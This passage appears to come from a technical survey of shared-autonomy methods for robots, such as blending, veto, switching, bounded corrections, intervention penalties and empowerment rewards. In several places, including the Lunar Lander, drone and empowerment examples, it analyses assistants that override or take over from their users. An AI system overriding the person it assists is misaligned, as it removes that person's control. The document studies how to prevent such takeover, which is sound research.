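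A stricter version executes an action only if both sides choose it, and otherwise uses the default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side wrongly chooses a dangerous action 10% of the time and that their errors are independent. The machine executes the dangerous action only 1% of the time. But if each side also misses 10% of the occasions when an action is necessary, the machine misses 19% of them. Requiring agreement therefore suits actions that do more harm when wrong than when late, such as a surgical cut. The benefit shrinks if both sides rely on the same misleading camera image, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

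### Weighted blending

Blending, the method that Javdani and colleagues compared with hindsight optimisation, takes a weighted average of numerical commands such as speeds or steering angles:

$$u = (1 - \alpha)\,a^h + \alpha\, a, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The person has full control at $\alpha = 0$, and the assistant has full control at $\alpha = 1$. Dragan and Srinivasa called this approach *policy blending* in *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation*. They divided it into predicting what the user intends and *arbitration*, which sets how much weight the prediction gets relative to the user's input. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, described the linear average as a de facto standard in shared-control path planning and cited eight papers on assistive wheelchairs that use it.

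The formula is simple, but choosing $\alpha$ is not, as *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) points out. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a constant 0.5, chosen heuristically. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), the weight rises with the robot's confidence about what the user intends, up to a cap of 0.8. The cap ensures that the user's input always has some effect, and the user can hand control to the robot by giving no input. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the weight should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and also on the individual user. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses blending in training, mixing a demonstrator's corrections with the robot's own action and training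 the robot further on the result.

Averaging can turn two safe commands into a dangerous one. In the earlier case of an obstacle dead ahead, let steering run from −1 (full left) to +1 (full right), and suppose that anything between −0.4 and 0.4 hits the obstacle. The person steers −1 and the assistant +1. Either command alone would clear it, but with equal weights the craft executes

$$0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 1 = 0$$

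and hits it. In general the blended command here is $2\alpha - 1$, so every weight between 0.3 and 0.7 causes a collision. A weight that climbs smoothly from 0 to 0.8 as the robot grows more confident passes through that whole range. If it does so just as the craft reaches the obstacle, the craft crashes even though both sides had a safe plan.

Trautman worked out which assumptions would make blending correct. Suppose a bell curve centred on the person's command, with variance $v_h$, describes how acceptable other actions are to her, and another centred on the assistant's plan, with variance $v_a$, describes how good they are for the task. The action that maximises the product of the two curves is

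$$u = \frac{v_a}{v_h + v_a}\,a^h + \frac{v_h}{v_h + v_a}\,a.$$

This is linear blending with $\alpha = v_h/(v_h + v_a)$, which gives the narrower curve the larger weight. But a bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent the assistant's options in front of the obstacle, where two are good and the one between them is terrible. Trautman's alternative keeps all the good options open until it has taken the person's command into account. In the steering example, the assistant would rate left and right equally, so her command of −1 would make the craft go left.

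Trautman also proved that linear blending is in general suboptimal on a joint measure of agreement with the operator, safety and efficiency. However, his own method maximises this measure by design, and the proof does not show that people would perform better with that method. The obstacle example doesn't depend on the measure, though, and is reason enough to be cautious about linear blending.

Reinforcement learning can avoid the problem if the designer includes the blending rule in the training environment. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and the person steering −1, the assistant's output can set the executed command anywhere from −1 to 0, and any output below 0.2 clears the obstacle on the left. An assistant that sees her command and is penalised for each crash can learn to choose such an output. The danger is greatest when the assistant plans its action separately and the system averages the commands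 afterwards.

Another solution is to combine plans instead of motions. In *SAFe-Copilot*, Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues (2025) argue that averaging low-level motions can produce a path that matches no sensible intention. Their system reduces the car's planned path to a label such as "stop" or "turn". It passes this label, camera images and a description of the driver's actions to a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The model infers the driver's intention, then chooses the driver's plan or the car's, or composes a new one. In one scenario, the driver swerves left to avoid an open car door while traffic approaches, and the model merges the two plans into a safer manoeuvre.

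People in a survey agreed with the system's decisions in 92% of cases. The researchers had written the driver's plans into 40 simulated scenarios, so the figure measures whether onlookers approve of the decisions. Drivers may feel differently when the car overrides them.

### Summed forces and bounded corrections

When a person and a robot hold the same instrument, as in the surgical set-up of Zhang and colleagues, the combination is physical:

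$$u = F^h + F^a.$$

Both inputs count in full, unlike in blending. If each side pushes towards the target with 5 newtons, the instrument receives 10 and may overshoot. Designers who use blending usually prevent this by making the weights add up to one. Equal and opposite pushes cancel, as they do in blending.

The advantage of summing forces, as in the force-feedback gas pedal, is that the person can feel when the assistant pushes against her. But to overrule an assistant that can push with 10 newtons, she has to push harder than that, which a tired or weak user may not manage. Lowering the assistant's maximum force makes it easier to overrule but less helpful. If she lets go, the assistant's force alone moves the instrument.

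A *residual assistant* adds a correction $\delta$ to the person's command, and the designer limits its size:

$$u = a^h + \delta, \qquad |\delta| \le \varepsilon.$$

Sha and colleagues train an assistant of this kind for robotic assembly. The executed command can never differ from hers by more than $\varepsilon$, whatever the neural network outputs. With a limit of 0.3, a command of −1 in the obstacle example stays at −0.7 or further left, so the assistant cannot steer her into the obstacle. Blending has no such fixed limit. Its formula is the same as

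$$u = a^h + \alpha(a - a^h),$$

so the correction grows with the disagreement. In the example, equal blending moved her command by a full 1.

The limit restricts helpful corrections as much as harmful ones. If she steers straight ahead, the assistant needs a correction of more than 0.4 to avoid the obstacle, so 0.3 is too small. But a correction of 0.3 can turn a command of −0.5, which would have cleared the obstacle, into −0.2, which hits it. The limit also applies to each command separately, not to the whole path. If commands set a velocity in metres per second, a constant correction of 0.3 moves the craft 3 metres off course in ten seconds, unless the person notices and steers against it.

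A more selective approach changes the command only when necessary. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) describes an earlier "minimal intervention" method that alters the command when the system would otherwise reach a state where collision is inevitable. In the steering example, a similar rule would leave −0.5 alone and move −0.2 just past −0.4. Unlike a fixed limit, this approach requires a reliable model of which commands lead to a collision.

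### Switching who is in charge

A switch $d$ can select one of the two inputs at each step:

$$u = \begin{cases} a^h & \text{if } d = \text{human} \\ a & \text{if } d = \text{machine.} \end{cases}$$

Switching is blending with $\alpha$ restricted to 0 or 1. In the obstacle example, it executes either −1 or +1, both of which are safe. But if the switch flips at every step, the craft alternates between hard left and hard right, and on average goes straight ahead into the obstacle. Switching every few moments also makes shared control close to traded control, with the same handover problems.

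The person can operate the switch with a button, or a program can operate it. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA* (2024), a program compares estimates of how good the person's action and the assistant's are, without knowing the person's goal, and executes one of them. Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, treat the switch itself as the thing to learn. Their program chooses who acts at each step so as to minimise the expected total cost

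$$\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \left[\, c_e(s_t, a_t) + c_c(d_t) + c_x(d_t, d_{t-1}) \,\right]$$

over an episode of $\ell$ steps. The term $c_e$ is the cost of what happens in the environment, such as hitting a stone. The term $c_c$ is the cost of giving control to a particular agent, and can reflect the effort that driving demands of a person. The term $c_x$ is the cost of a handover, which discourages constant switching. (Penalties and budgets for interventions, as in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021), serve a similar purpose.)

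A *two-layer MDP* models each step of shared control. In the first layer, a program chooses whether the human or the machine acts, based on the current state and who was last in control. The chosen agent then picks an action using its own policy, which is unknown to the program. In the second layer, the environment responds to the action. An ordinary MDP could merge the layers and record only how the state changes when the human or the machine is in control. Keeping them separate lets the program learn how the environment responds from every action, whoever took it, and reuse that knowledge with a different human or machine.

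Before each episode, the learning algorithm uses counts of its past observations to estimate a range of plausible values for each agent's behaviour and for the physics. It then picks the switching policy that would perform best if the most favourable values in those ranges were true. This optimism leads it to try options it has little data on. If an option turns out badly, the new data narrows the range and the algorithm tries other options.

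The guarantee concerns *regret*, the extra cost the algorithm incurs compared with the best switching policy for the same agents. With high probability, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total regret after $n$ steps is at most about

$$\ell\,|S|\sqrt{|A|\,n},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The square root matters most. Four times as many steps only double the bound, so the average extra cost per step shrinks towards zero.

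For a single team, the general-purpose algorithm UCRL2 has a slightly better bound, which contains the number of agents where the new algorithm's bound has $|A|$. In the researchers' driving task, with three actions and two agents, the new algorithm's bound is about a quarter higher. The new algorithm's advantage appears when several teams share the same physics. With ten teams and the task's roughly 1,900 states, its bound is less than half of UCRL2's, assuming the omitted constants are similar.

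The simulations fit this pattern. A car drove for ten steps along a three-lane road with grass, stones and other cars. The machine driver had learned on empty roads, while the simulated human made random errors in judging the cells ahead but handled traffic better. The algorithm learned to use the machine on quiet roads and the human in heavy traffic. With one team, it performed about as well as UCRL2 over 20,000 episodes, and with ten teams, it clearly outperformed UCRL2 over 5,000 episodes per team.

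The guarantee is of limited use for real drivers because it assumes that a switch does not change how each agent behaves. A driver who has not touched the wheel for ten minutes may drive badly just after she takes over. The handover cost $c_x$ can make such switches rarer, but the model does not include the decline in her driving. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues acknowledge that real people often violate this assumption. Regret also measures performance only against the best way of switching between the available agents, so switching between two poor drivers can produce almost no regret and still lead to a crash.

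### A gate that learns from people's judgements

Xue, An and Yan (2025), in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, use a learned switch for a different purpose. A person helps a learning agent during training, and afterwards the agent works alone. In many earlier methods the person has to watch the whole time and decide when to step in, which is tiring and leads to late or unnecessary interventions. Here a separate program, the *gating agent*, asks for help when it estimates that the long-term value of human control is higher:

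$$d = \text{human} \quad \text{if } Q_g(s, \text{human}) > Q_g(s, \text{machine}).$$

The person then takes over for a fixed number of steps. She reports whether the request was justified and whether she drove better than in her previous stretch. The gating agent learns from both answers. The learning agent receives a reward of −1 for the action just before each handover and 0 for its other actions. It never copies the person's driving, which protects it from her mistakes, assuming that people judge driving more reliably than they drive.

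Xue and colleagues prove that the combined behaviour during training earns at least as much as the better of the two policies, minus a penalty of

$$\frac{2\varepsilon_r}{(1 - \gamma)^2},$$

where $\varepsilon_r$ is the largest error in the reward that the system has inferred from the person's preferences. The penalty can be enormous. With a typical discount factor of 0.99 and an error of only 0.01, it is 200. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 100 in total, so the guarantee is then empty. The experiments are better evidence.

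The researchers tested the method on three simulated robots that learn to move, using neural networks of low, medium and high skill in place of the person. The method had the highest average score in eight of the nine combinations of robot and skill level. In the ninth, it scored 114.2 and a rival method, RLIF, scored 115.2, a difference well within the noise. The paper's claim that the method leads at every level is slightly too strong.

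They also ran a driving simulation with college students, adding random delays to the controls to imitate remote operation. The resulting agents completed 40% of test drives, compared with 19% for RLIF, the next best method. The students were involved in 39.5% of the training steps, compared with 100% for RLIF. The students rated the mental effort at 1.6 out of 5, compared with 4.7 for RLIF.

The safety results are less clear. The method had the fewest violations in training, but in testing it averaged 5.8 per drive, compared with RLIF's 3.9. Agents that drive further have more chances to hit something, which may explain part of the difference. Nobody shared control during the tests, so the study supports learned gates as a way to use a trainer's time but doesn't show whether drivers would accept one in daily use.

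### Propose and authorise

For slower decisions, the assistant can propose an action and leave the person to accept or reject it. If she accepts with probability $\rho(s, a)$ and otherwise acts on her own policy $\pi_h$, the transition function becomes

$$T(s' \mid s, a) = \rho(s,a)\, P(s' \mid s, a) + \bigl(1 - \rho(s,a)\bigr) \sum_{a^h} \pi_h(a^h \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a^h).$$

*Semi-Autonomous Systems with Contextual Competence Awareness* (Mahmud, Basich and Zilberstein, 2023) builds approval into the transition function in a similar way. Its examples include delivery vehicles supported by remote operators. At one autonomy level, the operator must approve each action, and the vehicle stays where it is if the operator refuses. At a higher level, the vehicle acts unless the operator takes over. Waiting for approval works if the vehicle can stand still, but a spacecraft would keep falling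 while its pilot decided.

The effect of a proposal can also depend on the situation. An attentive person may consider the advice to cross a bridge, while a distracted one may not notice it. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, represent this with an *interpretation function*:

$$\mathcal{I}: (A \times A^h) \times (L \times \mathit{At}) \to \Sigma \cup \{\bot\}.$$

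The function that combines the two inputs takes a joint action, such as "the robot advises, the person responds", and a context consisting of an autonomy level from $L$ and an attention level from $\mathit{At}$. It returns an outcome from $\Sigma$, or $\bot$ if the joint action makes no sense in that context. There are five example outcomes: the person acts, the robot acts, the robot advises, the robot asks for authorisation, or the interaction has failed and a recovery procedure starts. If the person accepts the robot's proposal, the person carries it out in the case of advice, and the robot does in the case of authorisation. Each outcome has its own transition, reward and discount functions.

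The result is still an ordinary MDP, whose state contains the task state, the autonomy level and the attention level. The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the joint action, so standard planning methods apply. The model requires the system to observe the person's attention. It also assumes that she takes the role the planner assigns her, such as considering a request, because the planner chooses both halves of the joint action and only her verdict is uncertain.

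The researchers illustrate the model with three bridges. Left to herself, the person takes a safe bridge worth 16.6 to her, because she discounts the future heavily ($\gamma = 0.2$). The robot plans further ahead ($\gamma = 0.99$) and would take another bridge, worth about 120. A third is worth about 132 if the robot proposes it and she crosses it herself. Asking her is therefore better than full autonomy if

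$$132\rho + 16.6(1 - \rho) \ge 120,$$

which requires her to accept at least 90% of the time.

These values mix two discount factors. If the robot's discount factor applies throughout, the threshold changes only slightly, to 89%. With her own discount factor, however, the third bridge is worth only 14.7, slightly less than the safe bridge, so she would have reason to refuse. The example's 95% acceptance rate depends on attention making her look further ahead, an effect that the model allows but the researchers did not test on people.

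In a simulated grid with the same bridges, the robot's best advice also depended on how attentive the simulated person was. At one position, the person's probability of accepting advice to go down towards a bridge rose from 0.47 to 0.86 as attention increased. At low attention, the best advice was to go left instead.

Shekhar and colleagues say that their framework adds no expressive power, since an ordinary transition function can encode the same behaviour, but it offers a clearer way to write that behaviour down. A designer can change the acceptance model once, and the change applies to every interaction with that outcome. In a transition table with one entry per state and joint action, she might have to find and edit many entries.

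The notation of Shekhar and colleagues is useful for a system with several autonomy levels and rules that are likely to change, but it adds little for a single fixed rule. The comparison with a flat table also favours the notation, because a well-organised MDP already separates these parts, as the researchers concede. Mahmud and colleagues, for instance, keep the probability of approval as a separate function. Shekhar and colleagues have not yet measured how much work their notation saves, and it does not help with the hardest part, finding out how often real people accept.

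### Which rule for which task

The choice of rule for combining the inputs depends mainly on how fast the task moves and whether actions between what the person and the assistant propose are safe. The rule also determines who prevails when the two disagree.

| Rule | Suitable tasks | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's output alone | Fast motion that the person can direct but not control precisely | The assistant |
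| Veto | Separate commands with a safe default | The assistant can block; only the person can start an action |
| Agreement | Rare actions that are hard to undo | Either can block; neither can act alone |
| Weighted blending | Smooth motion with no obstacle between the two plans | The person decides the direction if $\alpha < 0.5$ and both have the same range |
| Summed forces | Work with a shared instrument, where touch carries information | Whoever can push harder |
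| Bounded correction | Precise work in which the person's command is nearly right | The person, if her range exceeds the limit |
| Switching | Tasks with phases that one side does clearly better, and time to hand over | Whoever operates the switch |
| Propose and authorise | Slow decisions with lasting consequences | The person, if she checks the proposals |

Designers can also combine rules, for example by adding a bounded correction to the person's command and giving her a button that turns it off. The button only helps if she can react in time. If the correction is limited to 0.3 metres per second and she needs half a second to notice that it is wrong, the craft can move 15 centimetres off course before she responds. In a corridor with 10 centimetres of clearance, the limit would have to be below 0.2 metres per second.

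## Rewarding success without taking over

The combination rule limits how far an assistant can change the person's command, and the reward determines how much the assistant changes it within that limit. Suppose the assistant's output alone flies the Lunar Lander craft and the reward is the standard score. If the pilot fires a side engine for one frame longer than necessary, she loses 0.03 points out of 200 or more. An assistant that maximises the score will override her to avoid that loss, because the score has no term for whether the craft did what she asked.

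If the landing site is hidden from the assistant, the user's key presses are useful, but only as evidence about where to land. Once the assistant is sure of the site, further presses cannot change its best action, so it finishes the landing alone, like the corridor assistant that took over after one press. More training only brings an assistant closer to this behaviour.

A confident assistant can still be wrong, as when the feeding robot misjudged where the food was. Even when the assistant is right, constantly overriding the pilot deprives her of the feedback she uses to steer.

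### The acceptable action nearest to the command

Reddy and colleagues kept the reward for success and changed how the assistant uses the values it learns. Their reward has two parts. The programmer writes the first, which covers what every pilot needs, such as low speed and little tilt. The second, given at the end of an episode, is a large bonus for landing at that pilot's chosen site or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. The assistant doesn't need a formula for the second part, so a real person could provide it with one button press after each attempt.

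From this reward the assistant learns an action value $Q(s, a^h, a)$, with the pilot's command among the inputs as before. It then subtracts the lowest value available in the present situation,

$$Q'(s,a^h,a) = Q(s,a^h,a) - \min_{a'} Q(s,a^h,a'),$$

and executes the acceptable action most similar to her command:

$$u = \arg\max_{a \in F} f(a, a^h), \qquad F = \{a : Q'(s,a^h,a) \ge (1-\alpha)\max_{a'} Q'(s,a^h,a')\}.$$

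$F$ is the set of acceptable actions. The function $f$ measures how similar two actions are, which in Lunar Lander is the number of settings (steering and main engine) they share. Raising the tolerance $\alpha$ gives the pilot more control, from none at 0 to full control at 1, whereas raising the blending weight gives the assistant more.

Suppose the craft can only steer left or right, so there are four actions, and the pilot presses right with the engine off.

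| Action | Value | Settings shared with her command |
|---|---|---|
| Left, engine on | 10 | 0 |
| Right, engine on | 8 | 1 |
| Left, engine off | 2 | 1 |
| Right, engine off | 0 | 2 |

With $\alpha = 0$, only the action worth 10 is acceptable, and the craft reverses her steering. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the threshold is 4, so the first two actions qualify. The assistant picks the second, which keeps her steering and adds the engine she forgot, giving up 2 points of value to stay closer to what she asked for. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the third action also qualifies and ties with the second on similarity, so the programmer would need a tie-breaking rule. With $\alpha = 1$, the craft does exactly what she pressed.

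The subtraction matters when values are negative. If all four values were 20 points lower, the best action would be worth −10. Without the subtraction, the threshold at $\alpha = 0.6$ would then be −4, which even the best action would not reach.

Because the threshold depends on the spread of values in each situation, the assistant can override the pilot even when the choice hardly matters. With values of 100.10, 100.08, 100.02 and 100.00, it would override the pilot in exactly the same cases as in the table, although the best and worst actions differ by only 0.10. A single very bad option can also make the assistant accept mediocre actions it would otherwise override. If the worst action in the table were instead worth −90, the action worth 2 would become acceptable at $\alpha = 0.6$, even though it is still 8 points worse than the best.

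The values also understate the harm of tolerating the pilot's mistakes. The learning algorithm computes them as if the assistant would take its best action at every later step, but in use the assistant keeps accepting the pilot's actions. A mistake that loses 2 points once may lose far more if the pilot repeats it for a second (50 frames).

The researchers also tested a noisy pilot that took a random action 30% of the time. With the assistant, its success rate rose from 15% to 24% and its crash rate fell from 70% to 16%. For the pilot that only signals direction, the success rate rose from 0% to 6% and the crash rate fell from 100% to 65%. The 46% success rate given earlier for this pilot comes from a separate comparison. The researchers reshaped the feedback reward in some runs to help it, which may explain the gap. The best tolerance was about 0.5 for the slow and noisy pilots and 0 for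 the signalling pilot, whose key presses are informative but work badly as flight controls.

### Pretraining, then people

Because trial and error with a person is slow, Reddy and colleagues split the training into two stages. The assistant first trains without a pilot, using mostly the general part of the reward to learn to fly without crashing. It then plays with the user and adjusts to her commands and feedback.

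Their simulations partly support this scheme. The slow pilot succeeded 29% of the time with an assistant that had trained without a pilot, and 31% with one that had trained with that pilot. For the noisy pilot, the corresponding rates were 4% and 21%, so pretraining can evidently leave much of the improvement to the second stage.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander with and without an assistant prepared this way. The researchers strengthened the craft's legs because the normal game was too hard for people. They set the tolerance to 0.6 by judgement. When a participant pressed no key, the tolerance dropped to 0 and the assistant took its highest-valued action. A separate key let participants command the craft to do nothing. All twelve succeeded more often and crashed less often with the assistant ($F(1,11) = 165$ for successes and 260 for crashes, both $p < 0.0001$).

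Reddy and colleagues show the success rates only in a chart. Schaff and Walter (2020) read values between 30% and 80% from it in *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy*. The teams succeeded more often than the assistant alone, but also crashed more often. Participants found the assistant good at preventing crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and said it favoured stable flight so strongly that it slowed their descent.

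In a second study, four people flew a real quadrotor drone and had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The assistant knew where the pad was but not which object the person had to film. It had been pretrained in a simulator that treated the drone as a single point, with no wind and perfect sensors. People consistently reached the pad with the assistant but rarely without it ($F(1,3) = 44$ for successes and 62 for crashes, both $p < 0.01$).

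The researchers call this evidence mainly anecdotal because of the small sample. It also tests less of their method than it seems to, because they set the tolerance to 1 whenever the person pressed a key. At 1 every action is acceptable, so the drone followed the person's commands. When the person pressed nothing, the assistant flew. The person therefore chose who had control, which suited the task because people turned the camera towards the object first and then left the landing to the assistant. The evidence that the tolerance formula itself helps people comes only from Lunar Lander.

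### The smallest correction that is safe enough

The method of Reddy and colleagues needs a short list of possible actions to compare, and it needs feedback from the user on the task at hand. Schaff and Walter wanted an assistant for continuous controls, such as a throttle, that would need neither. Theirs is a residual assistant that learns to make its correction $\delta$ as small as possible on average while keeping its return above a threshold $d$:

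$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \delta \rVert\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) > d.$$

The return $J$ includes only what matters for any goal: not crashing, staying in bounds, flying slowly and level, and, in Lunar Lander, saving a little fuel. The assistant could satisfy the constraint on $J$ by cancelling every command and holding the craft still, so it must also minimise its interventions, though with the minimisation alone it would never intervene.

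Training turns the constraint into a price $\lambda$ for falling short:

$$\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \delta \rVert\right] + \lambda\,(d - J(\pi)).$$

While the return is below $d$, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ and the assistant concentrates on safety. When the return is above $d$, the algorithm lowers $\lambda$ and the assistant makes smaller corrections.

The choice of $d$ still determines how much control the person keeps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doing nothing gives a return of −100, corrections with an average size of 0.2 give 120, and near-total control with an average of 0.9 gives 180. The assistant makes only the small corrections if $d = 100$, but takes over if $d = 150$. Because the objective uses average return and average correction size, it allows a very large correction at a critical moment, unlike the fixed limit $\varepsilon$ in the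 last section. It also allows an occasional crash if the other flights go well.

The training partners were neural networks that imitated novice players. Sixteen new people then flew with the trained assistant, which was not adapted to any of them, and with a placebo that left their commands unchanged, without knowing which was which. In Lunar Lander, participants succeeded in 90% of attempts with the assistant, and every participant improved significantly (the largest $p$-value was 0.00001). They then used the same assistant to fly to a random point in the air, sometimes in a top corner of the screen, which required kinds of flying that were not part of its training. Every participant again improved significantly. Participants also rated the assistant as more consistent than the placebo, although the placebo never changed their commands. Schaff and Walter suggest that people who don't know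 the physics may blame the craft's behaviour on the copilot.

The 90% is higher than the 30% to 80% in the earlier study, but this doesn't prove that minimal corrections work better than a tolerance, because the two games differed. Schaff and Walter's game had continuous controls, while Reddy and colleagues' had on-off keys and a craft with stronger landing legs.

Flying a simulated drone to a floating target was harder. Of 16 participants, 11 crashed significantly less often with the assistant, but only seven succeeded significantly more often. The assistant often overrode people's commands in order to stabilise the drone, and they ran out of time. An assistant trained with a slow simulated pilot cut that pilot's crashes from 23% to under 1%, but it also cut successes from 68% to 6%. The assistant's return still rose, because the return counts crashes but not arrivals. An assistant with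 a goal-free reward can therefore still take over by keeping the person from reaching any target, even though it can't rush them to the wrong one.

### A price or a budget for interventions

In *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, Tan, Koleczek and colleagues fix the number of corrections and maximise performance, rather than minimising corrections for a fixed level of performance. They count interventions with $I(a, a^h)$, which is 1 if the executed action $a$ differs from the person's action $a^h$ and 0 otherwise.

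The simplest version charges a price $\lambda$ for each one:

$$\bar r = r - \lambda\, I(a, a^h).$$

In the four-action example, take $\lambda = 3$ and ignore future interventions. If the pilot chooses the action worth 8, an override would gain 2 but incur a penalty of 3, so the assistant leaves her command alone. If she chooses the action worth 2, an override gains 8, so the assistant intervenes. The spread of the other values no longer matters, so the assistant doesn't override her to gain hundredths of a point, and a disastrous fourth option doesn't make it tolerate worse choices. However, the penalty is the same for every change. When the assistant intervenes, it takes the action worth 10, even if this reverses her steering and the action worth 8 would not. A designer who cares about the difference could make the penalty grow with the size of the change.

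A small grid world in the same paper shows how the penalty for intervening changes the assistant's behaviour. The simulated person walks towards a target past water, and stepping into the water loses 10 points. When the penalty for intervening is high, the assistant intervenes only if the next step would lead into the water. As the penalty falls, it also corrects detours and begins to lead the person to the target.

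The second version sets a hard budget. The assistant's state becomes $(s, a^h, b)$, where $b$ is the number of interventions left in the episode. Each intervention reduces $b$ by 1. When $b$ reaches 0, the person's action always goes through, and the assistant receives a penalty if it tries to intervene. The state has to include the budget because the best action depends on it. An assistant with one intervention left should save it for a worse moment than an assistant with fifty. The limit is strict but may allow little control, since fifty interventions last only one second at 50 frames a second.

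The third version adjusts the price during training to reach a target rate of interventions $c$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\,\bigl(c - I(a, a^h)\bigr),$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. With $c = 0.1$, each intervention raises the price by $0.9\eta$ and each step without one lowers it by $0.1\eta$. The two balance when the assistant intervenes in one step out of ten.

Tan and colleagues compared all three methods with the tolerance method of Reddy and colleagues, using four simulated pilots in Lunar Lander and a noisy one in *Super Mario Bros.* For each setting, they trained ten assistants and tested each over 100 episodes. The fixed penalty achieved the best returns with the fewest interventions and beat the tolerance method in almost every case. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible return while intervening in 21% of steps.

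The other two versions did less well. The budget performed about as well as the tolerance method with three of the Lunar Lander pilots but very badly with the slow one, whose long episodes used it up. The self-adjusting penalty was comparable to the tolerance method overall, but the assistant tended to intervene often whatever the target, because a large enough gain outweighs the penalty. The paper presents a target of 0.1 as a way for users to say they don't want to lose control more than 10% of the time, but its results show that the method doesn't reliably keep to that limit.

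The researchers also mapped where the assistants intervened with the pilot that signals direction. With the fixed and self-adjusting penalties, the assistants intervened mostly on either side of the pad, where this pilot fires its side engines. With the tolerance method, they also intervened above the pad, where the pilot does nothing and the craft can simply descend.

None of these comparisons involved people. Tan and colleagues use the number of interventions as a proxy for the user's experience, which is questionable. In the feeding study by Javdani and colleagues, people preferred the method that gave more help even though they felt less in control. Doing nothing also counts as a command under this measure, so if a tired pilot lets go of the controls, every useful engine burst is counted as an intervention. In Reddy and colleagues' study, by contrast, the assistant could act freely when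 the pilot pressed nothing.

### Helping without a goal

Another approach rewards the assistant for how much the person can do, whatever she wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, used *empowerment*, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions can influence what happens later:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p}\; I(A_{1:T};\, S_T \mid s).$$

Here $A_{1:T}$ is a sequence of $T$ actions, $S_T$ is the state in which it ends, and $p$ is a probability distribution over such sequences. The mutual information $I$ measures how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the final state. If outcomes are certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct states the person can reach, which is 0 bits if she is stuck in one place, 2 bits if she can reach four, and 3 bits if she can reach eight. Opening a door helps only if it lets her reach somewhere new, so in one of the paper's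 illustrations a robot gains nothing by opening a door that is too small for her, or a second door to the same room.

The assistant's reward adds this to whatever general reward it already has:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}.$$

In a grid world, a simulated person stood at the centre with a heavy block on each side, and the assistant could move the blocks. When the assistant inferred the goal from a list of two possible goals that included the real one, the person reached it in every trial, in an average of 2.6 steps. The success rate fell to 50% when the list contained every cell, and to 55% when it contained two cells but not the real goal. The assistant sometimes put a block on the real goal, and the person then waited beside it and gave no further clue. The empowerment assistant always succeeded but took an average of 4.8 steps. Empowerment is therefore safer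 unless the assistant has a short list that includes the real goal, in which case inferring the goal is faster.

Computing empowerment for a flying craft takes too long for training with people. Du and colleagues used a faster substitute, the variance of the end points of ten random flights simulated from the current state. This substitute assumes that random disturbances are equally strong everywhere. Stronger gusts in one region would raise the variance there without giving the pilot any more control.

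They added this bonus to the method of Reddy and colleagues for Lunar Lander. In simulation, it raised the noisy pilot's rate of successful landings from 8.5% to 30.7% but made little difference to the slow pilot's. Twenty people then played 50 episodes with each of two assistants, one with the bonus and one without. Both assistants had pretrained with the slow simulated pilot and kept learning as each person played. The success rate was 17% without the bonus and 33% with it ($p < 0.0001$).

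Participants agreed more strongly that the assistant with the bonus had made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 out of 7, $p = 0.007$ after correction for multiple questions). They also reported more control over the craft (4.7 against 3.6), but this difference was not significant after the correction. In their comments, they described the craft as steadier and slower, but less responsive to left and right commands.

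The weight $c$ was only 0.001. When the researchers made it too large, the assistant overrode the pilot and hovered, which prevented landing. The objective rewards being able to reach many places, and a hovering craft can reach more of them than a landed one.

### More options than the person wants

People often pursue goals that close off others. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of the same conflict. Having a child leaves a family with fewer choices of holiday, but nobody would want an assistant to stop them from having one for that reason.

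Their own measure, *effective empowerment*, goes part of the way towards an answer. It counts the influence that the person's actions have when she behaves as she normally does, instead of the most influence she could have:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_h, \pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, I(a^h_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $s^+$ is a state some random number of steps in the future. States that she never tries to reach no longer count. Neural networks estimate this by learning to match present situations with the futures that follow them, once with her action as an input and once without. The assistant's reward is the difference between the two estimates. For example, if she ends up at the stove half the time overall but whenever she steps left, a left step that leads to the stove earns $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit.

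The mutual information in this definition can't exceed the uncertainty about her action. If she steps left or right with equal probability, an action can carry up to 1 bit. If she steps left 80% of the time, it can carry at most 0.72 bits, and if she always steps left, it carries none. The objective therefore gives the assistant some incentive to keep her where her next move is hard to predict, and little reward for helping her when she is heading steadily for one place.

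Myers and colleagues prove a link to the person's real reward. If she looks far enough ahead,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J},$$

where $\mathcal{J}$ is her average reward and $\beta$ measures how reliably she chooses better actions. More effective empowerment thus raises a floor under her reward. The proof assumes that her possible rewards are spread uniformly over all states and that every state is within reach eventually. The floor is an average over everything that anyone might want, so it gives no assurance to a particular pilot with a particular landing site.

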